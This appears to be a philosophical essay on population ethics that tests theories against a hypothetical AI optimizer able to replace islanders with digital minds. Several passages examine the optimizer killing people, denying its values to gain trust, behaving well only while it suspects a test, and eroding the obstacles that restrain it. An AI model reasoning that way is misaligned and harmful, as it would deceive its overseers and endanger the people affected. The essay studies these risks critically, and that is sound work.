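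Knutsson also makes the more controversial claim that nothing is ever positively good for anyone. He writes that even after major accomplishments, his main feeling has been relief. If he is right, traditional and negative utilitarianism agree about every case, because there is only suffering to add up. Many people will insist they have felt much better than neutral, and Knutsson is unsure what more he could say to them. His conclusion doesn't depend on this claim. He concludes that objections about killing everyone are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism, so they give no reason to prefer the traditional theory. He does not argue that they refute either one.

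Mogensen examines a view that lies between the two, on which happiness counts but there is some depth of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh. He shows that it follows from two claims that many people find plausible:

- However many happy lives we add to a population, adding enough slightly bad lives alongside them makes things worse overall.
- Some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

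He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that these comparisons are transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking. If one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of slightly bad lives, then *m* tortured lives would be no worse than *m* × *k* slightly bad ones, which contradicts the claim about torture. So one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Since enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of happy ones, one tortured life also outweighs any number of happy ones.

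On this view, replacement would be worse than keeping the islanders if one of the thousand new minds were tortured, provided that no islander's life was as bad. Mogensen does not endorse the view, but he thinks it is less vulnerable than negative utilitarianism to the objection about extinction. The threshold for torture could be so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever live such a life, and ranking populations does not by itself imply that anyone should act on the ranking. But an optimizer would act on it, and if it were confident of keeping every new mind above the threshold, the view would not protect the islanders.

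### Accepting the conclusion

Some utilitarians think this implication needs no defence. In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, richard_ngo (2019) asked readers of an online forum whether they accepted the implication of Suboptimal Earth. A commenter called Halstead answered that utilitarians inevitably would, because the case stipulates that replacement produces more welfare. He rejected testing moral theories against intuitions about particular cases. He argued that many moral intuitions evolved because they were useful, such as the taboo on incest and the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment. He added that mathematicians would not get far if they rejected every result in probability that people found hard to believe.

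Halstead offered two premises of his own, that only subjective experience matters and that personal identity does not. He asked why it would be bad if someone vaporized you in your sleep and a perfect clone appeared a millisecond later. He said that these premises, together with some plausible additional ones he didn't list, lead to utilitarianism. At least one of the unlisted premises must be that adding new good experiences to the world improves it, which people who reject replacement usually deny. His clone also has all the sleeper's memories and plans, whereas the minds that would replace the islanders needn't resemble them at all.

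Tännsjö gives a more attractive reason for welcoming humanity's successors. In a 2016 article for the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, he wrote that it is good for the old to die and make way for new generations, who see the world with fresh eyes. He expected genetically improved people to come next, followed by artificial intelligences. He asked readers to imagine a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". Knutsson, who translates the passage, knows of no place where Tännsjö defends killing people to bring this about.

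Much of the appeal of Tännsjö's picture comes from how wise and happy the successors are. In one version of the worked case, they are no happier than the islanders, and the total view would still favour replacement if they were far less happy. Someone who would gladly step aside for blissful robots might not do so for a larger number of mediocre lives, but on the total view stepping aside is right in both cases.

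According to an appendix to an earlier version of Knutsson's paper, Tännsjö also thinks a doctor should kill a healthy patient whose organs could save five other people, if there would be no bad side effects. Tännsjö argues that our reluctance is unreliable because it comes from an evolved aversion to using physical force, which is morally irrelevant. That argument would not explain away an objection to starving the islanders, because the optimizer could starve them by closing a valve. Knutsson considers another reason to distrust intuitions, that nobody can grasp very large populations or extraordinary happiness. He points out that one can restate the cases with ordinary lives and modest numbers. The island example already uses modest numbers, since it has only a hundred people and a thousand minds.

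It is harder to tell whether people object to the killing or to the outcome. Mogensen discusses Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in abject misery. Readers sympathize with the citizens who walk away, and he thinks this is because the city wrongs the child. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and nobody uses her suffering to make the city happy.

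A similar test for replacement is to imagine that lightning kills an islander and a somewhat happier person springs out of a rock. On the total view this may well be an improvement, but some people feel that something bad has happened on balance. If they are right, a rule against killing would not fully solve the problem, because nobody killed the islander. A utilitarian can answer that they are thinking of the islander's family and friends, whose grief already counts in the total. They may feel the same way even if the islander was a hermit, though intuitions about such unrealistic cases are probably not very reliable.

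Accepting the conclusion is a defence that applies equally to a powerful, well-informed agent, because it doesn't depend on any human weakness. It would also give the agent's designers no reason to prevent replacement.

### How strong is the case for the total view?

Anyone who accepts replacement because the total view implies it needs good reasons to accept the total view. Consistency is supposed to be one, because an agent that doesn't maximize the expected value of some function can end up accepting a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. But this doesn't determine which function to maximize. An agent could consistently prefer a hundred islanders to any number of new minds.

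Simplicity is a weaker reason than it looks. The formula is short, but to use it we have to specify what each *w* measures and how to compare one being's *w* with another's, and desire theories have no natural scale for this. Hedonists reply that they don't need to combine different people's preferences, because pleasure minus pain is one quantity and measuring it is a problem for science. In antidepressant trials, patients' reports of how they feel correlate with their brain activity, which is some evidence that moods are measurable in humans. But we can't infer from this how much pleasure there is in a computer program, or how many pleasures there are if two processors run the same program in parallel.

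A more serious argument for the total view proceeds by small steps. It starts with 100 beings, each with a lifetime welfare of 80, and adds 100 more at 10, which harms nobody and gives the newcomers lives worth living. The next step equalizes welfare and slightly raises the total, so that all 200 have 46. Another round would leave 400 beings at 29. If every step is an improvement, repeating the process with newcomers ever closer to zero eventually produces an enormous population of lives barely worth living, which must be better than the original population.

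Critics object that the steps look harmless only because they are described in numbers. At some step the world loses its last opera and its last piece of mathematics, and it isn't obvious that sharing welfare more equally makes up for that. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of each of a hundred steps, with independent doubts about each, would be only about 37 per cent sure of them all. A defender can answer that the steps all rest on the same two principles, so our doubts about them aren't independent. But one can also agree that it would be right to share with the worse-off people if they already existed, and still reject the sequence, because the prospect of losing the opera is a reason not to create them.

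Another argument is that possible people would prefer to exist. Nobody can ask them without first creating them, and the question is then whether to kill them rather than whether to create them. Their imagined preferences would also conflict, since some possible people would want to exist only if certain others did, and some only if certain others didn't. Others might be indifferent to existing, just as some living people are indifferent to dying but wouldn't kill themselves.

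Defenders of the total view also reply that strange cases are a poor test of a moral theory, because every theory has odd results in sufficiently odd circumstances. In ordinary life, replacement would be best only if killing someone were necessary to use some reliable way of producing happy people, which never happens. That reply is fair for someone who uses the theory to decide how much to give to charity, but such circumstances would not be odd for an optimizer that could manufacture minds and had a limited supply of power to run them.

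### Killing is never best in practice

A utilitarian can accept that replacement would be right in theory but argue that nobody will ever be in a position where it is the best option. People who attempt mass killing usually fail, and they provoke resistance and destroy the trust that everyone depends on.

Knutsson thinks the chance that killing everyone will someday be the best available act is roughly the same for both kinds of utilitarian. Negative utilitarians have practical reasons for restraint too. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, and if all animals died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Killing everyone would also be very hard, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and releasing pathogens seems more feasible but still extremely difficult. He regards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as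 humans across a wide range of tasks, as one of the most feasible routes to human extinction. Such an AI might then create many sentient beings, so killing everyone and replacing them may be more realistic than killing everyone without replacing them.

An AI with traditional utilitarian values might use up resources people need, turn people into raw material, or kill them to stop them from interfering. Knutsson thinks a careful, peaceful approach to building such a system could well be best even for a traditional utilitarian, because a mistake might prevent vast amounts of welfare or create vast suffering. This reason for caution weakens as the agent becomes more confident of success.

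In richard_ngo's discussion, Carl Shulman, who does not call himself a utilitarian, put more weight on cooperation. He argued that utilitarians should bind themselves not to harm anyone else, because they would gain more from trade than from conflict. Knutsson asked about a totalitarian leader so powerful that other people's wishes no longer mattered tactically. In the cheap version of the island case, cooperation would have to bring the optimizer more than 45,000 units to be worth more than replacing the islanders, who have little to offer an agent that already runs everything they own.

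Shulman replied that even a dictator might be dealing with someone stronger. The dictator might later meet aliens, or might be living in a computer simulation built to see how he behaves. Suppose the optimizer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is in a test, where nothing has any value, and that if it failed it would lose control of resources worth *M* units in the real world. It should spare the islanders if 0.01 × *M* is greater than 0.99 × 45,000, so *M* would have to be more than about 4.5 million. An agent that hoped to control a galaxy could easily have that much to lose, but its restraint would end once it was sure that nobody was testing it.

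Knutsson draws another consideration from work on decision theory. If the universe is very large, it may contain many agents that reason alike. An agent that decides to kill everyone who stands in the way of its values gains evidence that similar agents with other values are doing the same, so it may expect a better universe if it refrains. More power over its own planet would not remove this reason, because the other agents are out of reach. But the argument requires an unorthodox decision theory and a guess about how many such agents there are, and Knutsson told Shulman that new discoveries could undermine such speculative considerations.

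Shulman granted that one could rule out all these possibilities by stipulation, and that a committed utilitarian dictator would then commit atrocities. He took this as a reason for everyone else to keep such a person from gaining power. He also said he would reject replacement even without the practical considerations, mainly on contractarian grounds, which concern the terms that people with different aims could agree to. Magnus Vinding observed that a pure utilitarian can't give that answer.

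The commenter Wei Dai proposed a case without the conflict, in which nearly all humans have become utilitarians and settled the universe, and someone then invents a way to replace them with happier beings. Under utilitarianism, it would be right for them to replace themselves. Michael St. Jules found this much less repugnant, because people would be acting on their own beliefs and need not harm anyone else. Unlike these utilitarians, the islanders have not agreed to be replaced.

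Relying on practical obstacles has a more general weakness. An optimizer that refrains from replacement only because of these obstacles has a reason to reduce them, whereas a person who thinks killing is wrong welcomes them. If grief is the obstacle, the optimizer can kill whole families at once. If the new minds take too many resources to build, it can look for a better design. Each change lowers *T* in the condition for replacement until the inequality holds.

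### Firm rules against killing

The most developed defence comes from R. M. Hare. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) says that people need fairly simple principles for ordinary life, which upbringing has built into their characters. He compares this to driving, which would be impossible for someone who had to work out afresh at every moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. People also make decisions under stress, with little time, and they easily "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves. A man in trouble can persuade himself that a lie will do him a great deal of good and hardly hurt anyone, when an impartial view would show that its indirect harm far outweighs the benefit. *Moral Thinking*, a London Review of Books review of Hare's later book on the subject, adds that people have to act without perfect knowledge of the facts.

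These principles do more than save deliberation, because people who hold them feel guilty when they break them. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards. He is certain he ought to lie, but he would feel guilty anyway, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. A utilitarian with this kind of character would find it almost impossible to massacre an island's inhabitants, even if the calculation favoured it.

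But Hare says we need critical thinking to resolve conflicts between principles and to choose which ones to teach. In critical thinking, we ignore moral intuitions and look for a judgment we could accept from the position of everyone involved. He argues that this leads to the same judgments as act-utilitarianism. So the rule against killing is justified only by its results, which depend on who follows it.

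Suppose a person becomes convinced that replacing the islanders would be best. If she is right, acting on her conviction gains 45,000 units in the cheap version. If she is wrong, the islanders die, no new minds appear, and the loss is 5,000 units. If *p* is the chance that she is right, breaking the rule is worthwhile on average when 45,000 × *p* is greater than 5,000 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above one in ten. People who convince themselves that a massacre would be for the best are probably right far less often than that, so a person should keep the rule even when her calculation goes against it. But an optimizer that was right half the time would gain 20,000 units on average by breaking it.

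Hare's "archangel" is a thinker that has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, and can do all its moral thinking at the critical level. An ideal optimizer with the total view is an archangel in this sense. It has time to calculate, has no self-interest to bias the result, and would feel guilt only if someone had designed it to.

Knutsson's objections to this defence would hold even if the agent were human. A rule that usually has the best results doesn't change which act is right, so killing everyone could still be right in a particular case. The best rules also vary from person to person, and if enormous amounts of welfare were at stake, it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be ready to kill. If utilitarians should ever calculate instead of following rules, they should probably do so when a choice affects the whole population of the planet. The theory also applies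 to everyone, including a dictator who has never heard of it and acts out of hatred, so it isn't enough to say that no good utilitarian would kill everyone.

Hare's defence leaves even a highly intelligent agent one reason to keep firm rules, which is that others may be able to tell what it is disposed to do. People avoid someone who seems open to killing them. Before the islanders handed over their farms, they might have insisted on a commitment that the optimizer could not later undo. Even on the total view, this commitment would have been worth making if the optimizer could not otherwise have run the island. But a promise would not be enough. Knutsson remarked in the forum discussion that utilitarians may have reason to say whatever has the best results, and so to deny that they accept replacement when they do. richard_ngo said he would be dismayed if many people did this. An optimizer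 with the total view would deny it whenever doing so raised the total, and once it controlled the food supply, it would keep its promise only if breaking it would lose more than 45,000 units.

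## Average, critical-level and diminishing-value views

When a hundred islanders would be replaced by a thousand beings with modest but less good lives, the total view favours replacement because the thousand lives contain more welfare in total. Other population views also ignore whose welfare an outcome contains, but they give less weight to the number of lives. Some of them favour keeping the islanders in this case, although the result can depend on how many beings lived in the past and how well their lives went.

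### The average view

On the average view, one outcome is better than another if its average lifetime welfare is higher:

*V* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

The average covers the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, including the dead, so an optimizer can't raise it just by killing unhappy people. An early death lowers a person's lifetime welfare if their remaining years would have been good.

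Suppose first that nobody else has ever lived. If the optimizer keeps the islanders, average welfare is 80. If it replaces them, the worse version has a hundred lives of 30 units and a thousand of 50, which average about 48, and the better version averages about 94. The average view therefore favours keeping the islanders in the worse version and replacing them in the better one.

The islanders aren't very safe even in this version, because the optimizer could run 500 minds at double speed, each living through 100 subjective years. Total welfare would be the same, but the average would rise to about 88, so the optimizer would replace the islanders.

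The view also has odd results where nobody dies. In *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Sider (1991) retells a case of Parfit's in which Adam and Eve are alone in the world, each with a lifetime welfare of 100. They could create a hundred people, each with a welfare of 99, without lowering their own welfare. The average would fall to about 99, so the view implies that it would be wrong to create them.

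Hudson's *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* raises another objection to the average view. Suppose someone creates a hermit who will have a good life and never affect anybody. On the average view, this is an improvement if the ancient Egyptians had worse lives than the hermit will have, but it may not be if their lives were much better. Sider calls this absurd. For the same reason, an optimizer with the average view would need to study history before it could determine whether to kill the islanders.

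### How the past changes the result

Suppose that a million people lived and died before the islanders, with an average lifetime welfare of 40. The optimizer cannot change their lives. Keeping the islanders gives an overall average of about 40.004, while replacing them in the cheap version gives about 40.009, so the average view now favours replacement.

When past people are left out, the new minds lower the average, because they have 50 units each and the islanders have 80. Including past people brings the average close to 40, so each of the thousand new minds raises it slightly.

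Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose there is a background population of *z* beings whom the choice doesn't affect, with an average welfare of *c*. The overall average is then

*c* + [(*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*)] / (*n* + *z*)

where each *w* belongs to one of the *n* other beings. If *z* is much larger than *n*, dividing by *n* + *z* reduces every option's sum by almost the same proportion. The best option is then the one with the largest sum of *w* − *c*, so the average view ranks outcomes by adding, much as the total view does. With *c* at 40, keeping the islanders scores 100 × 40 = 4,000, and replacing them in the cheap version scores 1,000 × 10 − 100 × 10 = 9,000.

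Their theorem also implies that a background population of more than 700 people is large enough in this case. If past people had done better, the result could go the other way. With a large background population, the average view would keep the islanders in the cheap version if *c* were above 45, and in the better version if *c* were above 95.

Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with about 10¹¹ humans in all of history. Most of those mammals were small and died young, so their average lifetime welfare was probably close to zero and may have been negative. If it was zero, 78 of them would be enough to make the average view favour replacement in the cheap version. Counting a mouse for less than a person makes little difference, because weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons still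 leaves the equivalent of about 10¹³ humans.

With so many past animals in the average, the view would even accept new minds with a lifetime welfare of only 10, as the total view does. More than 1,500 past animals would be enough for this if their welfare averaged zero. Avoiding results like this was one of the main reasons for preferring averages to totals. Tarsney and Thomas use the name Repugnant Addition for the general result that adding a huge number of lives barely worth living to an existing population can be better than adding a smaller number of excellent lives.

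A defender of the average view could tell the optimizer to average welfare only over beings who live from now on. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better and can set agents with the same values against each other. In their example, the first agent must create one person with a welfare of either 0 or −1, and a second agent must later create either three people at 5 or one at 6. By the time of the second choice, the person at 0 would be dead, but the person at −1 would not yet have been born.

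If the first agent creates the person at 0, the second ignores her and creates one person at 6, so the average over everyone is 3. If the first agent creates the person at −1, the second creates three people at 5 to dilute her effect on the average, which is then 3.5. The first agent therefore creates the miserable person, although both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three at 5, which has an average of 3.75. An optimizer could conflict with its own later self in the same way.

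Ignoring the past might not protect the islanders. By Tarsney and Thomas's conservative estimate, about 10¹² wild mammals will live in the next hundred years, and most choices will hardly affect how many there are or how well they live. If their average welfare is near zero, these mammals can serve as the background population instead.

### Critical levels

On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its lifetime welfare is above some fixed level *c*:

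*V* = (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*)

The critical-level view uses the sum that the average view approaches when the background population is large, but the designers choose the critical level, *c*. When *c* is zero, this is the total view. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend a positive level, partly because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

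| Critical level | Keep the islanders | Replace them, cheap version | Replace them, better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 53,000 | 103,000 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 59,000 |
| 45 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 53,500 |
| 60 | 2,000 | −13,000 | 37,000 |
| 95 | −1,500 | −51,500 | −1,500 |

The optimizer replaces the islanders if the critical level is below 45 in the version where each new mind has a lifetime welfare of 50, or below 95 in the version where each has 100. Each threshold is 5 units below a new mind's lifetime welfare because a thousand new minds must together make up for the islanders' loss of 5,000 units.

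A high critical level gives no reason to kill the islanders. They have already been born, so they count in every outcome, and killing them without creating anyone lowers the score by 5,000 whatever the level is. But a high level does give a reason for them not to have children. If the level is 96, which is high enough to protect the islanders in the better version, adding a child with 80 units of welfare, the same as an islander, lowers the score by 16. Hong (2024) remarks in *Group prioritarianism* that anyone who sets the level far above the welfare of the best digital minds should advocate extinction. On the island, that would mean letting the present generation live out their lives without having children.

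A positive critical level also implies that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare. Arrhenius (2000) calls this the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. At a level of 96, adding a hundred people with lives as good as the islanders' changes the score by −1,600. Adding ten people whose lives each contain 50 units more suffering than happiness changes it by only −1,460, so adding the ten is better on this view. In a stronger version of the conclusion, any population in which everyone's life is bad is better than some sufficiently large population in which everyone's life is good but below the critical level.

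The average view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, as Greaves notes in the survey *Population axiology*. If the hundred islanders were the only people who had ever lived, adding a thousand people at 50 would lower the average from 80 to about 53, while adding ten at −50 would lower it only to about 68.

Greaves describes the choice of a level as a dilemma. If it is low, a large enough population of lives barely above it will be better than any population of excellent lives. As it rises, the Sadistic Conclusion becomes harder to accept, because better lives count as making the world worse. A level of 10 would avoid the most shocking cases but would not protect the islanders in either version.

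Even a high critical level protects the islanders only if the new minds' lives are short enough. In the cheap version, a single very fast mind would have all 50,000 units to itself. To stop the optimizer from replacing the islanders with that mind, the designers would have to set the level above 45,000, far higher than any human life would reach.

Critical-level theorists might try to avoid this problem by setting a level for each year of life instead. But if an islander and a new mind each have a welfare of 1 a year, only a level of at least 1 a year would stop replacement. If the level were above 1, each further year of the islander's life would make the world worse, and the optimizer would have a reason to kill her even if it created nobody else.

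### When extra lives count for less

The average view seems least plausible for small populations, such as Adam and Eve, and the total view for very large ones. In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) proposes a compromise on which increases in population have more value when there are few people than when there are many. As Sider explains, Hurka compares this to how we value animals. People will go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species simply because so few are left.

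In the simplest variable-value view, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size:

*V* = average welfare × *f*(*n*)

The function rises as the population grows, but it gradually levels off. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, discusses a version called Theory X′, for which Arrhenius gives the formula

*f*(*n*) = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹

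where *k* is between 0 and 1. In a small population, if *k* is close to 1, every term is close to 1, so the view behaves like the total view. In a very large one, further people add almost nothing to *f*, and the view behaves like the average view.

Whether the islanders live can depend on *k*. Suppose nobody else has ever existed. In the cheap version, if *k* is 0.99, keeping them scores about 5,070 and replacing them about 4,820. If *k* is 0.999, the scores are about 7,600 and 32,200. In the better version, replacement scores higher at every value of *k* because it raises both the average and the number of lives. A background population again strengthens the case for replacement. Tarsney and Thomas's proof implies that if more than 700 past people had an average welfare of 40, every view with the simple formula would favour replacement in the cheap version, whatever the shape of *f*.

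Someone could still choose a function under which extra people soon add very little value. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, argue that this choice has its own drawback. They start from the modest requirement that adding one person who is very well off by today's standards, such as a professor in a rich country, should not make the world worse. They also assume that humanity's future will be long and prosperous, so most people who ever live will be better off than the professor.

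One of the views they test multiplies average welfare by *n*^α, with α between 0 and 1. It becomes the average view at α = 0 and the total view at α = 1. If the average person has γ times the professor's welfare and the population is large, adding the professor makes things worse unless α is at least about 1 − 1/γ. For a future in which people are on average three times as well off as the professor, α must be at least 0.67 to avoid this. At that value, about 32 million people with a welfare of 0.1 are better than a thousand people with a welfare of 100. The published version of the paper, *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (2024), calls the resulting views "nearly totalist".

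On the island, with no background population, this view favours replacement in the cheap version whenever α is above about 0.21. If α were low enough to keep the islanders, it would be bad, in a large population, to create anyone whose welfare was more than about 21 per cent below average, however good her life was. Someone who thinks the professor's life is worth adding even if the average person is twice as well off would need an α of at least 0.5, and so would have to accept replacement.

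Sider describes, but doesn't endorse, a different kind of diminishing-value view that discounts people's welfare by rank. It counts the happiest person's welfare in full, the next happiest person's a little less, and so on. On this view, adding a good life always improves the world. Taking welfare from a badly off person to benefit the best-off one can also improve it, even if the best-off person gains less than the other loses. An optimizer with this view might put the whole supply into one very fast mind, since that mind's welfare would count in full.

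Ranking people from the worst off upwards protects the islanders better. Suppose the worst-off being's welfare counts at a weight of β, the next at β², then β³, and so on, with β below 1. If the optimizer kills the islanders, they become the worst off and get the largest weights, while each further new mind gets a smaller one. With nobody else in the ranking and β below about 0.989, no number of new minds with lifetimes of 100 units could make up for the islanders' deaths. But Spears and Stefánsson calculate that β must be above 0.99999995 if adding the professor to today's population is not to make it worse. With weights that close to equal, a thousand new minds easily outweigh a hundred islanders. (One enormously fast mind can also overcome a moderate discount, at 0.98 for example.)

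Ng prefers the total view for impartial comparisons, but thinks we may choose to be partial where our own interests are at stake. That would allow the islanders to resist replacement, though an optimizer told to be impartial would have no such reason to spare them.

### Protecting humanity as a group

Hong's group prioritarianism is a diminishing-value view designed for the case of AI replacing humanity. Hong wants to show that people who think only welfare makes outcomes better or worse can still oppose replacement. The difficulty is a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, on which replacing a happy human with ten digital minds makes the world better if each has a hundred times her welfare and all ten can live on the resources that support her. Repeating the exchange eventually leaves no humans. Total, average and critical-level views usually imply the principle, at least if the critical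 level isn't extremely high.

Hong's solution is to apply diminishing value to the welfare of groups. He gives the example of a choice between a nature reserve that would save the last hundred polar bears and a shopping mall that would benefit a thousand people. Many people would save the bears even if the mall produced more welfare. This might mean that biodiversity matters in itself, but Hong thinks we can explain the judgment by saying that welfare counts for more when it goes to a worse-off group. For humans and digital minds, the formula is

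*V* = *g*(total human welfare) + *g*(total digital welfare)

where *g* rises more and more slowly as a group's welfare increases. Hong uses the square root as an example. To apply this to the cheap version, let *r* be the share of the island's resources that goes to people, and count only welfare from now on. The value of each split is then

√(5,000 × *r*) + √(50,000 × (1 − *r*))

which is highest when *r* is one eleventh. That is enough for about nine of the hundred islanders. The score is about 234.5, compared with 223.6 if the new minds get everything and 70.7 if the people do. In the better version, the people's share is one twenty-first, and fewer than five of them live.

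More generally, if digital minds produce *e* times as much welfare per unit of resources, the square root gives humans a share of 1/(1 + *e*). This matches Hong's figure of roughly 0.1 per cent for minds a thousand times as efficient. A tiny share of the universe's resources could still support an enormous number of people. On the island, the humans' share would be so small that about ninety-one of the hundred people would die, although humanity would survive.

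A function that levels off faster would save more islanders. With the natural logarithm, each group gets half of the resources however efficient the new minds are, so fifty islanders live. Even a rule that ranked outcomes only by the welfare of the worse-off group would save only about ninety-one people once the new minds counted as a group, because it would make the two groups' totals equal. The formula also adds up welfare within each group, so the optimizer could replace the surviving islanders with other humans who needed less food.

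Counting past welfare can make the islanders' position worse. Hong accepts that a group's past welfare affects how much it should get now, and sees this as an advantage because it can support reparations to a group that suffered oppression. The islanders have already had 3,000 units of welfare, while the new minds have had none. If we add those 3,000 units to the human total and keep the square root, the best split gives the islanders nothing. With the logarithm, they get a fifth of the resources, enough for twenty people. Past welfare might be too small to matter in Hong's own example, which divides the resources of the whole universe, but on the island it is more than half as much as the people could still gain.

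The result also depends on how we divide beings into groups. Suppose the optimizer designs ten equally efficient kinds of digital mind, and each kind counts as a separate group. If we use the square root and count only future welfare, the islanders' share falls to 1/101, enough for one of them. If each individual counted as a group, the view would become ordinary prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the welfare of worse-off individuals. Hong suggests that relevant groups are usually those that help explain large differences in welfare. He adds that humans and AI systems could be separate groups even if they were equally well off, as they are each year in the cheap version. He leaves a full theory of groups to others, but says it must rely partly on our judgments about which distributions are better. Designers who wanted to protect the islanders would therefore have to list the groups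 in advance.

Hong discusses another awkward case, in which a few royals live splendidly while a vast number of poor people have lives barely worth living. If the poor are numerous enough, their total welfare exceeds the royals', and the formula can favour creating one more royal with a mediocre life over doubling the welfare of every poor person. Using a variable-value view within each group might fix this, because large numbers of poor lives would no longer make a group count as well off. Hong also considers accepting the result, since a view that always favoured the masses might have humans give everything to insects.

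None of these calculations gives the optimizer a reason to create the new minds. Hong wants the view to be "in favor of making groups happy, but neutral about making happy groups", so he holds that outcomes containing different groups are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. An island with only people is incomparable with one where people and new minds live together, and with one where new minds have replaced the people. The last two are comparable with each other because both groups exist at some time in each.

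So the formula ranks nine islanders and about nine hundred new minds neither above nor below a hundred islanders living alone, which means it doesn't prohibit the optimizer from creating the minds. Once they exist, the square-root formula that counts only future welfare requires the optimizer to move ten elevenths of the supply to them.

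## Person-affecting views

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". An optimizer that followed this slogan would count the 5,000 units of welfare the islanders lose by dying but ignore the 50,000 that a thousand new minds would gain by existing.

Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, traces these views to two claims. The first is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would be worse for her, but if she never existed, there would be nobody for it to be worse for. Killing the islanders is worse for each of them, and if these two claims are true, creating the new minds is better for nobody.

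### Who counts as extra

Person-affecting views treat some people as extra, and hold that the welfare of extra people doesn't matter in the same way as everyone else's. Thornley distinguishes four main views by whom they treat as extra:

- presentism: people who do not exist yet
- necessitarianism: people whose existence depends on the choice
- actualism: people who do not exist and never will
- comparativism: people who exist in only one of the two outcomes under comparison

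Presentism and necessitarianism both favour keeping the islanders in both versions of the case, because they count the islanders' 5,000 units and none of the new minds' welfare. Presentism excludes the new minds because they don't exist yet, and necessitarianism excludes them because they will exist only if the optimizer makes them. A billion ecstatic minds would therefore count for no more than a thousand contented ones. Only necessitarianism counts a child who will be born next year whatever anyone does. This difference would rarely matter on the island, because an agent that controls the food supply could prevent any birth.

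Actualism gives the islanders much weaker protection. If the optimizer keeps them, they are the only actual people, and keeping them was right. If it replaces them, the new minds are actual too, so their 50,000 units count, and replacing the islanders was also right on a version of actualism that treats never existing as a welfare of zero. Either choice would be right once made, so the rule can't help the optimizer decide between them. Thornley notes that a requirement of this sort, which applies to an agent only if the agent complies with it, has little force before the agent chooses.

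With two outcomes, comparativism agrees with necessitarianism. They come apart when there is a third. Suppose the optimizer could also create the thousand minds, run each for a single year at a welfare of 1, and use their inventions to raise each islander's lifetime welfare from 80 to 90. A comparativist who gives no weight to extra good lives would make three comparisons:

- Sharing is better than keeping the islanders alone, by 1,000 units, because the islanders gain and the minds are extra.
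- Replacing the islanders is better than sharing, by 43,000 units, because the same minds exist either way and gain 49,000 while the islanders lose 6,000.
- Keeping the islanders alone is better than replacing them, by 5,000 units, because the minds are extra again.

These rankings form a circle. A necessitarian avoids it by counting only the islanders, who exist in all three outcomes, and chooses to share. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, suggests breaking such circles with a method from voting theory. A chain of comparisons is as strong as its weakest link, and an option is wrong if the strongest chain from it to some rival is stronger than the strongest chain back. Here the chain from keeping to replacing, by way of sharing, has a strength of 1,000. The direct link from replacing to keeping has a strength of 5,000, so replacing the islanders is wrong.

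If the minds' inventions were more valuable, the islanders could die because of them. Suppose sharing raised each islander's lifetime welfare to 140. The comparison in favour of sharing would then have a strength of 6,000, and replacing would still beat sharing by 38,000. The weakest link in the chain from keeping to replacing would be 6,000, which exceeds 5,000, so Thomas's method would require replacement.

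### Why the form of the view matters

McMahan concluded in 2025 that the population view, not the theory of welfare, decides whether persons are replaceable. It depends on whether the view is impersonal or counts only effects on individuals who exist independently of the choice. A hedonist who counts only those effects can reject replacement as firmly as any desire theorist. Hart's objection that new desires can outweigh old ones applies to a desire theorist who accepts an impersonal view.

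In the worked case, keeping the islanders scores 5,000 units more than replacing them once the new minds are left out of the sum, whether a unit of welfare is a unit of pleasure, satisfied desire or achievement. The debit view, which McMahan rejects, is an exception because it favours the islanders even without a person-affecting view. The theory of welfare still determines how the optimizer treats the people it keeps. A hedonist optimizer, for example, might fit them with electrodes.

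McMahan also objects to Singer's use of Parfit's two women. Each woman faces what Parfit called a Same Number Choice, since a child is born either way, but replacement changes how many beings ever live. On the island, 100 people live in total if the optimizer keeps the islanders, and 1,100 beings live in total if it replaces them.

To show that this matters, McMahan compares two pairs of acts. Parfit thought that the reason to create someone who would live to 80, instead of a different person who would live to 60, is as strong as the reason to save a 60-year-old who would then live to 80. Each act adds 20 years. In the second pair, one act saves a 20-year-old, who would then live to 80, and the other creates a person who would live to 60 where otherwise there would be nobody. Each adds 60 years of good life, but it is hard to believe that the reasons are equally strong, and Parfit never claimed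 that they were.

This removes one of Singer's arguments for replacement but does not show that replacement is wrong. McMahan himself believes there is some moral reason to create a person who would have a good life.

### Fixed and updating lists

The islanders' safety so far has depended on the new minds not existing. Suppose the island's supply doubles to 2,000 units for one year, and a visiting engineer uses the surplus to start a thousand new minds. The supply then returns to 1,000 units a year for the next 50 years.

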